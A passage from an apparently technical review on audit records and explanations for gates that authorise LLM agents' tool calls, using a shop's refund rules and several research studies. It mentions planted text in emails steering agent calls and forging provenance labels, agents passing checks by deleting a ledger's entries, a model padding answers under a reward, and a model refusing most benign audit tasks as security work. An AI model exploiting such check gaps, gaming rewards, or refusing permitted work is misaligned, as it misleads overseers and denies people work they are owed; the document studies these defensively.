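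*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a design that tracks the origin of each field separately. A customer's email might be an acceptable source for the order number but not for the account or for a claim that a manager has approved the refund. The design records what influenced the choice of a value as well as where its text came from. The name "issue_refund" always comes from the shop's own list of tools, but if an email prompted the agent to call that tool, the email is recorded as an influence. The design also records what influenced the decision to make a call at all or to repeat one. If the origin of a protected field is unknown, the gate rejects the call.

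Santos-Grueiro tested the prototype on 400 programming tasks and observed no unauthorised action getting through. But only 231 of the tasks were completed safely, so a company might hesitate to impose checks this strict.

Recording influence is also difficult in practice. A language model takes in its whole context at once, so a cautious record may have to list everything the model had read as a possible influence on every field. Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar problem with summaries. If a summary gets the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately. For the account number, the shop can use a simpler method and have ordinary code copy it from the order record, so that the model never chooses it.

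Software outside the model should record these origins, because an attacker can fake a label in the text itself. In the study of existing logs that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying each tool's output to the call that produced it.

### Delegation and summaries

The shop might later have a general support agent pass refunds to a specialised refund agent. According to Tallam, existing policy engines typically reduce such a chain to its most recent caller. The gate would then identify only the refund agent, although P1 depends on the staff member at the start of the chain.

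Tallam treats the whole chain as the requester and allows it to do only what every member may do. Suppose a staff member may refund up to 500 euros but the support agent passes on permission for only 200. A refund of 480 euros should then fail, even though P1 alone would permit it. To explain the denial, the record must show each step and its limit. Shah and Kathrotia would record the task and permissions that one agent gives another, the origin of the material it hands over, and the result returned. Microsoft's entry has a field for the agent receiving a task, so an auditor would have to rebuild a longer chain from several entries.

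When a conversation outgrows what the model can read at once, the surrounding software replaces the earlier part with a summary, usually written by a model. This process, called compaction, can drop limits that the user set. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of the constraints users had stated. For example, "Refund up to 480 euros, to the original account only" could become "process the customer's refund". Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, observed 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as if the user had written it. The audit trail should therefore keep the user's own messages word for word, even after the agent has stopped reading them.

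Memory that lasts between sessions can lose information in the same way. A system that merges stored notes may keep a claim but drop the limits on its use, so that "the customer says a manager approved this" becomes "a manager approved this". Shah and Kathrotia cite research that found this loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

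To measure how much the links between inputs and outputs matter, they ran 240 multi-step tasks through a prototype and planted a fault in half of them. With the full record, an automated search found the step that caused the fault in 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs. Without the links it found 48.3 per cent, and with only a log of tool calls, 16.7 per cent. They designed the record with such faults in mind, so 98.3 per cent is probably optimistic for faults nobody anticipated. The large drop without the links is more informative, since the faults were the same in both cases.

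### Why the reasons can't wait

A company could store only the agent's messages and actions, and work out the reasons later if anyone asked. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues tested how well that works. They collected runs of simulated agents and asked questions about individual actions, such as which policy clause governed an action or where one of its arguments came from. Each question had one correct source among many irrelevant steps.

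Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right source for about 61 per cent of the 839 questions whose answers human reviewers had not disputed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for about 68 per cent. These figures combine four kinds of question. The full test set had 269 questions about policy clauses, and Sonnet answered 54.3 per cent of them correctly. In one case, an agent had asked a customer to confirm a new address before changing it. The correct clause required explicit confirmation before any change to the database, but Sonnet chose a general statement of what the agent could help with.

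Liu and colleagues developed a specialised method that got 85.9 per cent of the policy questions right, which still leaves about one in seven wrong. Newer general models may do better too. But part of the difficulty is that the evidence can be ambiguous. Reviewers flagged 17.6 per cent of all the benchmark's questions because another source was also plausible. If two clauses could each justify an action, even a better model can't tell which one the gate applied. The gate has that information when it reaches its verdict, and can store it in a few bytes.

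Storing all of a deterministic gate's results is worth the space, even though an auditor can recompute them, because the two sets can be compared. If P1 matched request A in May but does not match when the request is evaluated again, the facts, the rules or the software must differ from what the gate used in May. When a person or a language model makes the judgement, any reason not stored at the time is lost.

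### Full content or hashes

Storing these records takes little space. If each record takes 2 kilobytes and the company's agents take a million actions a day, the records add up to 2 gigabytes a day, or 366 gigabytes over 183 days, which fits on one ordinary disk. Half a year is only an example, because the law determines how long a company must keep its records. Two kilobytes is a fairly generous allowance, since the records in Shah and Kathrotia's prototype averaged between 421 and 711 bytes, depending on the type, with action records the largest.

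The records are small because they mostly hold identifiers and hashes. A hash is a short string computed from content. The same content always gives the same hash, and any change almost certainly gives a different one. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a document is the one the agent read, but can't recover the document from it. Hashing also helps an auditor detect changes to the record itself.

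Keeping everything in full would take much more storage. If each action came with 100 kilobytes of conversation and documents, the same half year would take 18.3 terabytes. Screenshots take even more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that screenshots for a thousand steps would take hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for text records that point to content stored elsewhere. The audit trail for an agent that works through a screen still needs the original screenshots, because nobody can retrieve an earlier screen from a website that has since changed.

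Recording full content also stores customers' private information in one more place. Open Policy Agent can remove chosen fields before it sends an entry to storage, and it lists the removed fields in the entry. This protects customers, but if the shop removed both account numbers from the record for request A, an auditor could no longer re-evaluate F1.

It makes sense to record in full whatever the rules test, and to store only a hash and a pointer for long documents and conversations. The pointer leads to the full text, which stays in a separate store with tighter access for as long as anyone may need to read it. If the shop deletes a conversation and keeps only its hash, an auditor can recognise a copy found elsewhere but can't recover what the customer wrote from the hash.

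For account numbers, the shop can use a keyed hash, which depends on a secret key as well as the number. An ordinary hash would give little protection, because someone could hash every possible account number and look for a match. Equal account numbers produce equal hashes under the same key, so an auditor could compare the two hashes and confirm that F1 did not apply, without seeing either number.

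## Explaining why an action passed

The decision record for request A, the 480-euro refund, lists P1 as the determining rule. "Allowed by P1" is correct but incomplete, because under the shop's convention an action passes only if at least one permitting rule matches and no forbidding rule does. If the agent had asked to send the same 480 euros to a different account, P1 would still have matched, but F1 would have blocked the payment.

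The record explains why an action passed by listing the result of every rule, which is manageable with five rules. In a company with 200 rules, almost every line would read "did not match", and the auditor would have to work out which of those lines mattered. A shorter explanation lists the facts that together guaranteed the pass.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about explaining the verdicts of such gates, defines this kind of explanation exactly. Let *x* be a request and *g*(*x*) the gate's verdict on it. A set *S* of facts is sufficient if *g*(*x*′) = *g*(*x*) for every request *x*′ that matches *x* on all the facts in *S*. The facts in *S* then determine the verdict, whatever the other facts are. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any fact from it would make it insufficient.

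The deletion algorithm finds such a set:

1. Start with all the facts, which are always sufficient together.
2. Take out one fact and check whether the remaining ones still force the verdict.
3. If they do, leave that fact out for good. If they don't, put it back.
4. Do this once for every fact and return the set that is left.

Request A has six facts: the requester's role, the amount, whether a manager's approval is on record, whether the account is the original one, the refund count and the fraud flag. The algorithm therefore makes six checks.

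| Check | Fact taken out | Could another value change the verdict? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | role | yes, P1 does not match other roles | keep |
| 2 | amount | yes, P1 does not match above 500 euros | keep |
| 3 | manager's approval | no, P1 matches with or without it | drop |
| 4 | account | yes, F1 matches a different account | keep |
| 5 | refund count | yes, F2 matches from four refunds | keep |
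| 6 | fraud flag | yes, F3 matches a flagged customer | keep |

The shop could write the five remaining facts as the explanation "support staff requested 480 euros, to the original account, for a customer with two recent refunds and no fraud flag". The record includes the missing approval because P2 tests for approval, but its absence did not affect this verdict.

One round of checks is enough because removing facts can't make an insufficient set sufficient. If the other five facts can't guarantee the verdict without the role, no subset of them can either. Each remaining fact is indispensable in this way, so request A has only one minimal sufficient reason.

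Other requests pass for more than one reason. If a manager had also approved the 480 euros, P1 and P2 would both permit the refund. Either the role or the approval would then be enough, together with the amount, the account, the refund count and the fraud flag. The deletion algorithm returns only one of these two reasons, because it drops whichever of the role and the approval it tries to delete first and keeps the other. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) notes that the order can change the result of this kind of procedure. A gate should therefore use a fixed order, so that identical requests get identical explanations.

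The approved refund also shows why a program can't simply change one fact at a time and list those that reverse the verdict. If only the role changes, P2 still permits the refund, and if only the approval is removed, P1 still permits it. The program would therefore list neither fact, wrongly implying that anyone could get this refund without approval.

Each check has to cover every value of the missing facts. The shop's rules compare the amount in euros only with 500 and 5,000, so all amounts fall into three ranges. The other five facts each have two relevant values, such as "support staff" and "any other role". A computer can evaluate all 3 × 2⁵ = 96 combinations almost instantly, and only five of them pass.

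Somebody also has to decide which combinations of facts are possible. Suppose another of the shop's systems flags every customer who reaches four refunds. A customer without a flag would then always have fewer than four, so request A's reason would no longer need to include the refund count. This shorter explanation is correct only while the flagging system works. An auditor who doesn't want to assume that should let the two facts vary independently and keep the refund count in the explanation.

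### What would have blocked request A

Changing any one of the five remaining facts would have blocked request A. Two of them are numbers and so have a margin. The amount is 20 euros, or 4 per cent, under its limit. The refund count is two short of the four at which F2 applies, a margin of 50 per cent. The role, the account and the fraud flag have no margin.

By percentage, the amount came closest to causing a block. But a program that looked for the smallest absolute difference would choose the refund count, because 2 is less than 20.

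Engineers who monitor robots have the same problem when they score a system by its smallest margin. In an example from *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), a robot's position must be above 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, and its battery above 30 on a scale of 0 to 100. At position 6, the score is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100, so the score doesn't show that a battery at 31 is almost at its limit.

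The usual remedy is to convert each margin into a share of some range before comparing them. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) suggests using known operating bounds. The shop would still have to choose the bounds, and its choice would affect the comparison. Twenty euros is 4 per cent of P1's limit but 0.4 per cent of the 5,000 euros that P2 allows. Explanations of decisions such as loan refusals also depend on comparing unlike quantities, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that past data alone cannot put such quantities on a common scale.

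Even when two margins are in the same unit, which one is smaller can depend on whether they are compared as amounts or as percentages. For example, a refund of 4,900 euros that a manager has approved is 100 euros, or 2 per cent, below its limit. Request A is closer to its limit than this refund in euros, but further from it in percentage terms. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes the same reversal in tests of physical systems.

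The right scale depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor who suspects that staff keep refunds just below the limit should look at the amounts, while one who wants to predict which customers will soon be refused should look at the refund counts. Storing each value next to its limit, in the original unit, lets the record be used for both. A report that lists one "closest constraint" should state which scale was used to choose it.

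The two limits also block in different ways. If request A had been for 501 euros, it would have been implicitly denied, like request C, because no rule would have permitted the refund. With four recent refunds, F2 would have forbidden the refund. A search that looks only at forbidding rules will therefore miss the amount limit, which is the nearest limit in percentage terms.

The difference matters because another permit can replace a missing one. With a manager's approval, a refund of 501 euros passes under P2, and request A's margin grows from 20 euros to 4,520. No approval gets a refund past F2. A program should therefore calculate the margin for the whole gate by finding the largest amount that would still pass with the other facts unchanged.

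### The GlassGate experiments

Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether language models can find minimal sufficient reasons. They wrote a policy for an agent gateway, called GlassGate, in which every request has ten facts, such as the tool, the target domain, the caller's role and the number of earlier violations. Each fact has a short list of possible values, which gives 124,416 possible requests. A program can evaluate all of them and list every minimal reason for every verdict, so the researchers could mark each model's answer right or wrong without relying on anyone's opinion.

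GlassGate checks nine rules in order until one matches. The first eight block actions, and the ninth, R9, allows everything else, which is the opposite of default deny. R9 is therefore the determining rule for every pass, so an auditor who reads "allowed by R9" learns only that no other rule matched.

Two or three facts are enough to explain a block, because a single matching rule blocks an action and each blocking rule has two or three conditions. Explaining a pass takes three to six facts, because together they must rule out all eight blocking rules. One fact can rule out several rules. For example, read-only access rules out the three rules that apply to write or administrator access, a routine purpose rules out three more, and a tool that neither sends data out nor makes payments rules out the last two. In the shop, each forbidding rule tests a different fact, so request A's reason needs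 a separate fact for each rule.

Many facts in a request look relevant but aren't. In one test, an agent tried to email credentials to a public web domain. The message also contained personal data, the caller was not authenticated and had two earlier violations, and the declared purpose was destructive. The deletion algorithm made ten checks and kept only the tool, the domain and the credentials. Blocked requests contained an average of 3.55 such misleading facts.

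Three models attempted the same 120 requests. For each request, a model received the request, its verdict, and a list of the facts and their possible values, but not the rules. It then had 30 turns. On each turn it could either submit an altered request and see the verdict, or ask whether a chosen set of facts was sufficient. A repeat of the test added a one-sentence instruction to remove any fact that the verdict did not need.

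| Model | Sufficient answers | Exact minimal reasons | Exact, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 58% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 50% | 51% |

Flash-Lite's answers were usually sufficient but averaged about two unnecessary facts each. An auditor would waste time on irrelevant details but rarely miss a cause. Without the instruction, a quarter of Haiku's answers left out something necessary, which is worse in an audit trail because the explanation still looks complete.

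Sonnet scored low mostly because it often answered in the wrong format. On 55 of the 120 requests, it twice replied in ordinary prose instead of giving the structured answer the test required, so the software recorded an empty answer. When Sonnet used the right format, it was exact 92 per cent of the time without the instruction and 94 per cent with it. But those were mostly easier requests, and Haiku did about as well on them.

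A fourth model, Claude Opus 5, refused 99 of the 120 requests because it treated them as a security task. Its answers to the other 21 were all exact, but none of those requests had a minimal reason with more than three facts. An audit log that relied on such a model would have gaps wherever the model refused.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm. It found an exact minimal reason for 92 per cent of 64 GlassGate requests. Haiku with the instruction reached 81 per cent on the same requests, but the sample is small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers then tested the small model on three public policies it had not seen, with between three and ten facts. Its answers were still sufficient 94 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent were exact. It had learned a routine for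 ten facts, and made about ten checks even when a policy had only three. Haiku was exact on all 47 requests that both models attempted.

Another attempt used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The first reward gave more weight to including every relevant fact than to leaving out irrelevant ones. Within 25 training steps, the share of exact answers fell from 58 to 33 per cent because the model padded its answers with irrelevant facts. A company that grades its explanations only for completeness could easily encourage the same padding.

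None of the models matched the deletion algorithm, which was exact every time. Changing one fact at a time was exact for 52 per cent of the 64 requests. A company that runs its own gate can use the algorithm to find the facts and, if it wants, a language model to turn them into a readable sentence. The models' scores matter more to an outsider who can query a gate but cannot see its rules. The scores come from one policy that the researchers wrote themselves, so other gates may give quite different results.

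### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that gives logical reasons for its results, although it tests claims in text and not actions. Given a chatbot's answer to an employee's question about parental leave, for instance, it compares the answer with the company's leave policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models first translate the text into logic, separating the premises (what the employee said) from the claims (what the chatbot answered). A solver then tests the claims against the policy. The main results are:

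| Result | Meaning | Explanation returned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | the premises and the rules prove the claim | the supporting rules, and a scenario in which the claim is true |
| Invalid | the claim contradicts the rules | the contradicting rules |
| Satisfiable | the claim could be true or false | one scenario in which it is true and one in which it is false |
| Impossible | the premises conflict with the rules, or either conflicts with itself | the conflicting rules |

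In AWS's example, a rule makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave after more than 12 months. An employee says she has worked full-time for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible. The check returns "valid", with that rule as support. If she had not said how long she had worked there, the check would return "satisfiable", perhaps with 18 months in one scenario and 6 in the other. Comparing the two scenarios shows which fact is missing.

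These results correspond closely to sufficiency checks. "Valid" means the premises are sufficient for the claim, though they may include facts the proof doesn't need. "Satisfiable" means they are not sufficient, and the two scenarios prove it. AWS advises customers to log the supporting rules and the scenario for audits. Each rule comes with its policy version, so an auditor can look up the right text.

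However, claims are not denied by default. Suppose the employee had worked there for only eight months and the chatbot still told her she was eligible. The rule makes some people eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else, so the result would be "satisfiable", not "invalid". To get "invalid", the company has to write another rule making everyone else ineligible.

The translation is the weakest part. The solver's reasoning is sound, but AWS warns that the language models may translate the text incorrectly, and that a "valid" result covers only the claims they translated. In its example, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the service might find the claim valid.

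The checks also report findings without blocking anything, so the customer's application has to act on them, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains. If the refund agent tells a customer "your refund meets our policy", the service can test that sentence, but the agent may still have sent the money to the wrong account. A gate that evaluates the actual refund call receives the amount and account as separate values, so it could use the same kind of solver without translating ordinary language.

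### Passes where no constraint applied

An action can pass a constraint because it met the requirement or because the constraint didn't apply to it. GlassGate's second rule blocks payments unless the caller has elevated authorisation. A transfer with that authorisation passes this rule, and so does a calendar lookup, because it isn't a payment. The result in both cases is "did not match". If 10,000 actions passed the rule and all were lookups, the company has no evidence about how the rule handles payments.

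Researchers who verify software call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) uses a standard example, the requirement that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. A system that never sends a request meets this requirement.

Minimal sufficient reasons help to show whether an action passed because it met a rule's requirement or because the rule didn't apply. The reason for the authorised transfer must include the caller's authorisation, because a payment can't pass the rule without it. The reason for a lookup by someone without elevated authorisation must include the tool, because the rule doesn't apply to lookups. A company can also split each rule into the situations it covers and the requirement it imposes, and record "not applicable" separately from "requirement met".

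The same problem can affect a whole test. *SOCpilot* (2026) checked language models' plans for responding to security incidents against a set of rules. All the violations involved two rules about approvals. Two other rules never fired because they needed evidence that none of the released test cases contained, so the results don't show whether the models would have followed them.

Missing data can also produce an empty pass. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes automated checks on agents' finished work. One check required a ledger's debits to equal its credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because an empty ledger balances and has no uncategorised entries. Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the names of law reports on its own reference list, so a document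 citing an invented case from an unlisted report passed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 such checks in their own published collection, all of which had passed review. Reviewers are likely to miss this kind of fault because each condition is reasonable when read separately. The count comes from one team's code, so it can't serve as an estimate for other companies. The team's remedy is to make each check first confirm that the thing it examines exists.

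The shop's gate could make similar mistakes. "No fraud flag" might mean that the shop reviewed the customer and found nothing, or that the customer isn't in the database. A refund count of zero might mean that the ledger search used the wrong customer number. The gate should confirm that it found the customer's entry before it relies on a missing flag or a zero count. But an overly strict requirement, such as a refund history, would block every new customer's first refund.

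Some rules can't work as written. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn written policies for airline and retail help desks into rules for a gate. Their software compared the proposed rules with the tools' actual arguments and found structural defects in 37 per cent of the airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail rules. Some would have blocked too much, such as one that required authentication before any action, including the lookups that authenticate a customer. Others tested arguments that their tools didn't have. If a gate skips rules it can't evaluate, as Cedar does, a forbidding rule of this kind never blocks anything. The record would show an error each time the gate tried the rule, but an auditor who overlooked the errors might assume the rule was working.

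### When requests cannot be enumerated

A program can test every possible request to GlassGate, but many gates have too many. To confirm that a set of facts is sufficient for a decision, a program has to check that no combination of values for the remaining facts would change it. Suppose a decision depends on *n* facts with *N* possible values each, and the proposed reason contains *k* of them. Testing every combination of the others takes *N*ⁿ⁻ᵏ evaluations, as Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) explain in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*. One of their datasets had 34 facts, and a typical explanation contained 10 of them. Even with two values per fact, checking one such explanation this way would take 2²⁴ evaluations, or nearly 17 million. With ten values per fact, it would take 10²⁴.

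Some programs save time by testing a proposed reason only against past cases. The shop could do this with its old refunds, but if nobody had ever asked for payment to a different account, the program would treat the account as irrelevant. Geng and colleagues measured how often such shortcuts fail for machine-learning models. On one standard dataset, 97.4 per cent of the reasons from a program that used only past cases failed in at least one possible case. For a program that accepted reasons with a high estimated probability of holding, the figure was about 87 per cent.

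Searching for a single exception is often faster. Geng and colleagues fix the facts in the proposed reason and use another program to look for a change to the remaining facts that reverses the decision. If no such change exists, the reason is sufficient. Otherwise, the reason must also include at least one of the facts the program changed.

If a gate's rules are logical formulas, a solver can do this search without testing the combinations one by one. The deletion algorithm then needs only one solver query per fact. If a query times out, the program can keep that fact. The explanation will still be sufficient, but it may include an unnecessary fact, and the program should record that possibility.

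Finding the shortest reason is harder. The deletion algorithm guarantees only that its answer contains no unnecessary facts, and a different set of facts might be smaller. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) places the search for the shortest reason in a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than those an ordinary solver handles. The gain would probably be small for most gates. On GlassGate, the deletion algorithm's answers were on average 0.27 facts longer than the shortest ones.

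A request may also have several minimal reasons. More than half of GlassGate's possible requests have at least two, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that the number can be large when facts have many possible values. Listing them all would make the explanation too long, so the company must decide in advance which one to show.

If the record contains the facts and the exact version of the rules, a program can compute the reason months later, and only for the payments somebody asks about, so the gate doesn't have to do it while a customer waits. The shop could compute reasons immediately for its largest refunds and leave the rest until an auditor needs them.

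The deletion algorithm can't explain the verdict of a language model that reviews actions, because no set of facts forces that verdict. If a rule requires the model's approval, the minimal sufficient reason for a refund might include "the reviewer returned allow", but not why the reviewer did so.

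## Explaining why an action was blocked

People who ask why an action was blocked usually want to know how to get it allowed. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a kind of explanation that helps with this by stating which facts would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that the bank would have made the loan if the person had earned £45,000.

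A counterfactual explanation of this kind gives the actual values of some variables, and other values that would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same. It describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, not how the system works inside. Wachter and colleagues had machine-learning models in mind, which can contain millions of variables that no customer could make sense of. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. For instance, someone who already earns £45,000 could tell from the explanation that the bank had the wrong income on file.

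Ideally, the explanation describes the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that would alter the decision. But Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because some facts are easier to change than others. They suggest offering several alternatives, and changing related facts, such as income and career, together where that is more realistic.

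Comparing a refused request with someone else's successful one is a less reliable way to explain a refusal. In a loan example from *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025), an applicant is refused because debt payments take up 40 per cent of their income. The comparison with a successful applicant lists this difference, but also the two applicants' credit scores of 680 and 700. The credit score had nothing to do with the refusal, so raising it would not change the decision.

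### The smallest change that gets a request through

A minimal change is a set of facts that would reverse a gate's verdict if they all changed, but not if any one of them stayed the same. Request B was for a payment of 480 euros to a different account, for a customer with five refunds in the past 30 days. If the agent corrects only the account, F2 still blocks the payment because of the refund count. If the count falls below four but the account stays wrong, F1 still blocks it. The minimal change therefore contains both facts.

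A program can find a minimal change by reversing the deletion algorithm. It starts by letting all six facts vary, then fixes them at their actual values one at a time. If the request could still pass for some values of the facts that can still vary, the newly fixed fact stays fixed. Otherwise, the program lets it vary again. For request B, the role, the amount, the missing approval and the absence of a fraud flag can all stay fixed. Fixing either the account or the refund count makes a pass impossible, so the minimal change alters both.

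### A denial with no determining rule

Request C, for 900 euros to the original account without a manager's approval, matched no rule, so its list of determining rules is empty. *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (Kanno, 2025) shows a real log entry for such a case. Kanno requested a refund of 2,000 dollars from a preview version of AgentCore with a rule that limited refunds to 1,000 dollars. The entry gives the verdict "DENY" and the reason "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies", but doesn't mention the amount or the limit.

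An administrator who sees only this message may fix the problem by allowing too much. Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators deal with denied access and found that many security misconfigurations came from trial and error. They argue that a lack of adequate feedback is one of the basic causes. At the shop, an administrator might raise P1's limit to 1,000 euros, which would allow request C and every other refund of that size support staff ask for.

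To explain why request C was blocked, the gate has to find which conditions of each permitting rule were not met. Either a lower amount or a manager's approval would have been enough, so request C has two minimal changes. The program returns the approval if it holds the amount fixed first, and vice versa. The shop should have the program start by holding fixed the facts that are hardest to change, so that it suggests changing easier ones.

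### Obstacles behind the first one

If a gate stops at the first failing rule, staff learn about request B's refund count only after they correct the account. A request that fails five rules could be blocked five times before it passes.

A gate that evaluates every rule can still leave an obstacle out of its response. Suppose request C had also named a different account. Cedar would return F1 as the only determining rule, because an explicit deny lists only the forbidding rules that matched. After the account was corrected, the request would fail again, this time with an empty list, because still no permit rule matched. If the record includes the result of every rule, staff can see both problems at once, since P1 and P2 appear as "did not match".

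In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) measured how often requests are blocked for more than one reason in GlassGate, a test policy for agents. The policy stops at the first rule that matches. Of its 67,876 possible blocked requests, 24,308 have two or more minimal sufficient reasons. In 70 per cent of those cases, dealing with one reason would leave the request blocked.

### When a change can work

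A request's minimal sufficient reasons, the smallest sets of facts that force the verdict, determine which changes can work. Let Δ be the facts that somebody changes, and let 𝓡(*x*) be the collection of all minimal sufficient reasons for blocking request *x*. Then:

some alteration of Δ gets *x* allowed ⇔ Δ ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every *R* in 𝓡(*x*)

A change can reverse the verdict only if it alters at least one fact in every minimal sufficient reason. Mathematicians call such a set of facts a hitting set.

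If the change leaves one reason untouched, all the facts in that reason keep their values, and by definition they force the denial whatever the other facts are. Conversely, if no alteration of Δ lifts the denial, the facts outside Δ force it by themselves, so they contain a minimal sufficient reason that Δ doesn't touch.

Request B was blocked for two reasons, {account} and {refund count}, so both facts must change for it to pass. Request C was blocked for one reason, {amount, approval}, so changing either fact can be enough. If request C had also named a different account, its reasons would be {account} and {amount, approval}, and the account and at least one of the other two facts would have to change. The new values also matter, because F1 would still block request B if its account were changed to another wrong one.

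An explanation that gives one of several reasons is therefore enough only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. Arunkumar uses the theorem to predict from the rules alone which explanations will fail, but does not present the theorem itself as new.

### What the requester can change

Some facts define what the requester is asking for. If the customer in request C is owed 900 euros, a refund of 500 would pass but would leave 400 unpaid. Arunkumar calls such facts the goal and holds them fixed. The program removes them from each reason before it looks for a change. Request C's reason shrinks from {amount, approval} to {approval}, so the useful advice is to ask a manager to approve the refund.

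The shop has to decide what the customer's goal is, because that can determine whether any advice is possible. If the customer in request B only wants the refund, the shop can suggest a different account. If the customer wants the money in the new account because the old one is closed, the account is part of the goal. That account is enough to block the refund, so changing anything else won't help. The shop should then explain that its present rules don't allow it to pay into that account.

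Other facts are outside the requester's control, such as their age when they apply for food assistance. The refund count in request B is less fixed, because the customer can wait until two of the five refunds are more than 30 days old. A program could use the dates in the refund ledger to state the first day the request would pass. A customer can't remove a fraud flag, but the shop can after a review, so the advice should go to whoever can act on it.

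Recourse is a change the requester can make without asking for something else. To find it, a program fixes the goal and the unchangeable facts, then searches the remaining facts. If even changing all of them together wouldn't be enough, the requester has no recourse, and the explanation should make that clear.

### Seven rule systems

Arunkumar rewrote seven published rule systems as small programs and worked out the reasons for every possible denial. Two of the systems come from Cedar's example policies and two from the public policy library of Gatekeeper, software that accepts or rejects requests to Kubernetes. The other three are US rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. The percentages below cover only denials that have several reasons once the goal is fixed.

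| Rule system | Denials with several reasons | No single reason is enough | The requester can't change enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, shared documents | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95% | 15% |
| Cedar, code repositories | 16 of 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, allowed image sources | 192 of 448 | 100% | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, privileged containers | 56 of 276 | 100% | 0% |
| Food assistance | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95% | 45% |
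| Student aid | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100% | 86% |

In six of the seven systems, when several reasons block an action, fixing just one of them is almost never enough to get it allowed. The code repository policy is the exception because its reasons all depend on the requester's role, so changing the role resolves them all. In the benefit systems, each disqualifying condition blocks the application by itself, like the shop's forbidding rules.

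These figures count every combination of facts once, including combinations that few real applicants have. They describe the structure of the rules, and can't show how many families a housing office turns away for several reasons. The programs also simplify the law. For example, the one for food assistance covers only people who live alone. Arunkumar decided which facts were goals and which were unchangeable, and different choices would change the last two columns.

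### Explanations written by language models

A company might give the rules and the request to a language model and ask it to explain the denial. In one of Arunkumar's cases, a family applies for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Either fact bars the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the correct regulation, but didn't mention the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the home would still disqualify it.

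To find out how often this happens, Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. The test used 420 denials, 30 with a single reason and 30 with multiple reasons from each system, though the larger models received only the 210 with multiple reasons. The standard prompt contained the request, the verdict and the rules, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Each model answered each prompt five times. Another model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the denial without changing the goal. If so, the explanation counted as giving recourse. Arunkumar checked 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the software on 95 per cent of them.

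On the denials with several reasons, the 11 smallest models gave recourse in between 23 and 70 per cent of cases. The five commercial models managed 92 to 99 per cent, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at the top. Success fell as the number of reasons rose, even for the strongest models:

| Reasons, with the goal fixed | 11 small open models | 4 open models with reasoning switched on | 5 commercial models |
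|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

When there were four or more reasons, a successful explanation had to cover at least 4.5 facts on average, which is a lot to fit into two to four sentences. The commercial models ran at low reasoning effort. When three of them repeated the hardest cases at high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76 to 93 per cent and GPT-6 Luna from 76 to 88, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76 to 78.

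### Why checking for correctness misses the problem

A company testing its explanations would probably check whether the reasons were true. Arunkumar measured how well such checks separate explanations that give recourse from those that don't. The measure is how often a check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, counting ties as half. A perfect check would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5.

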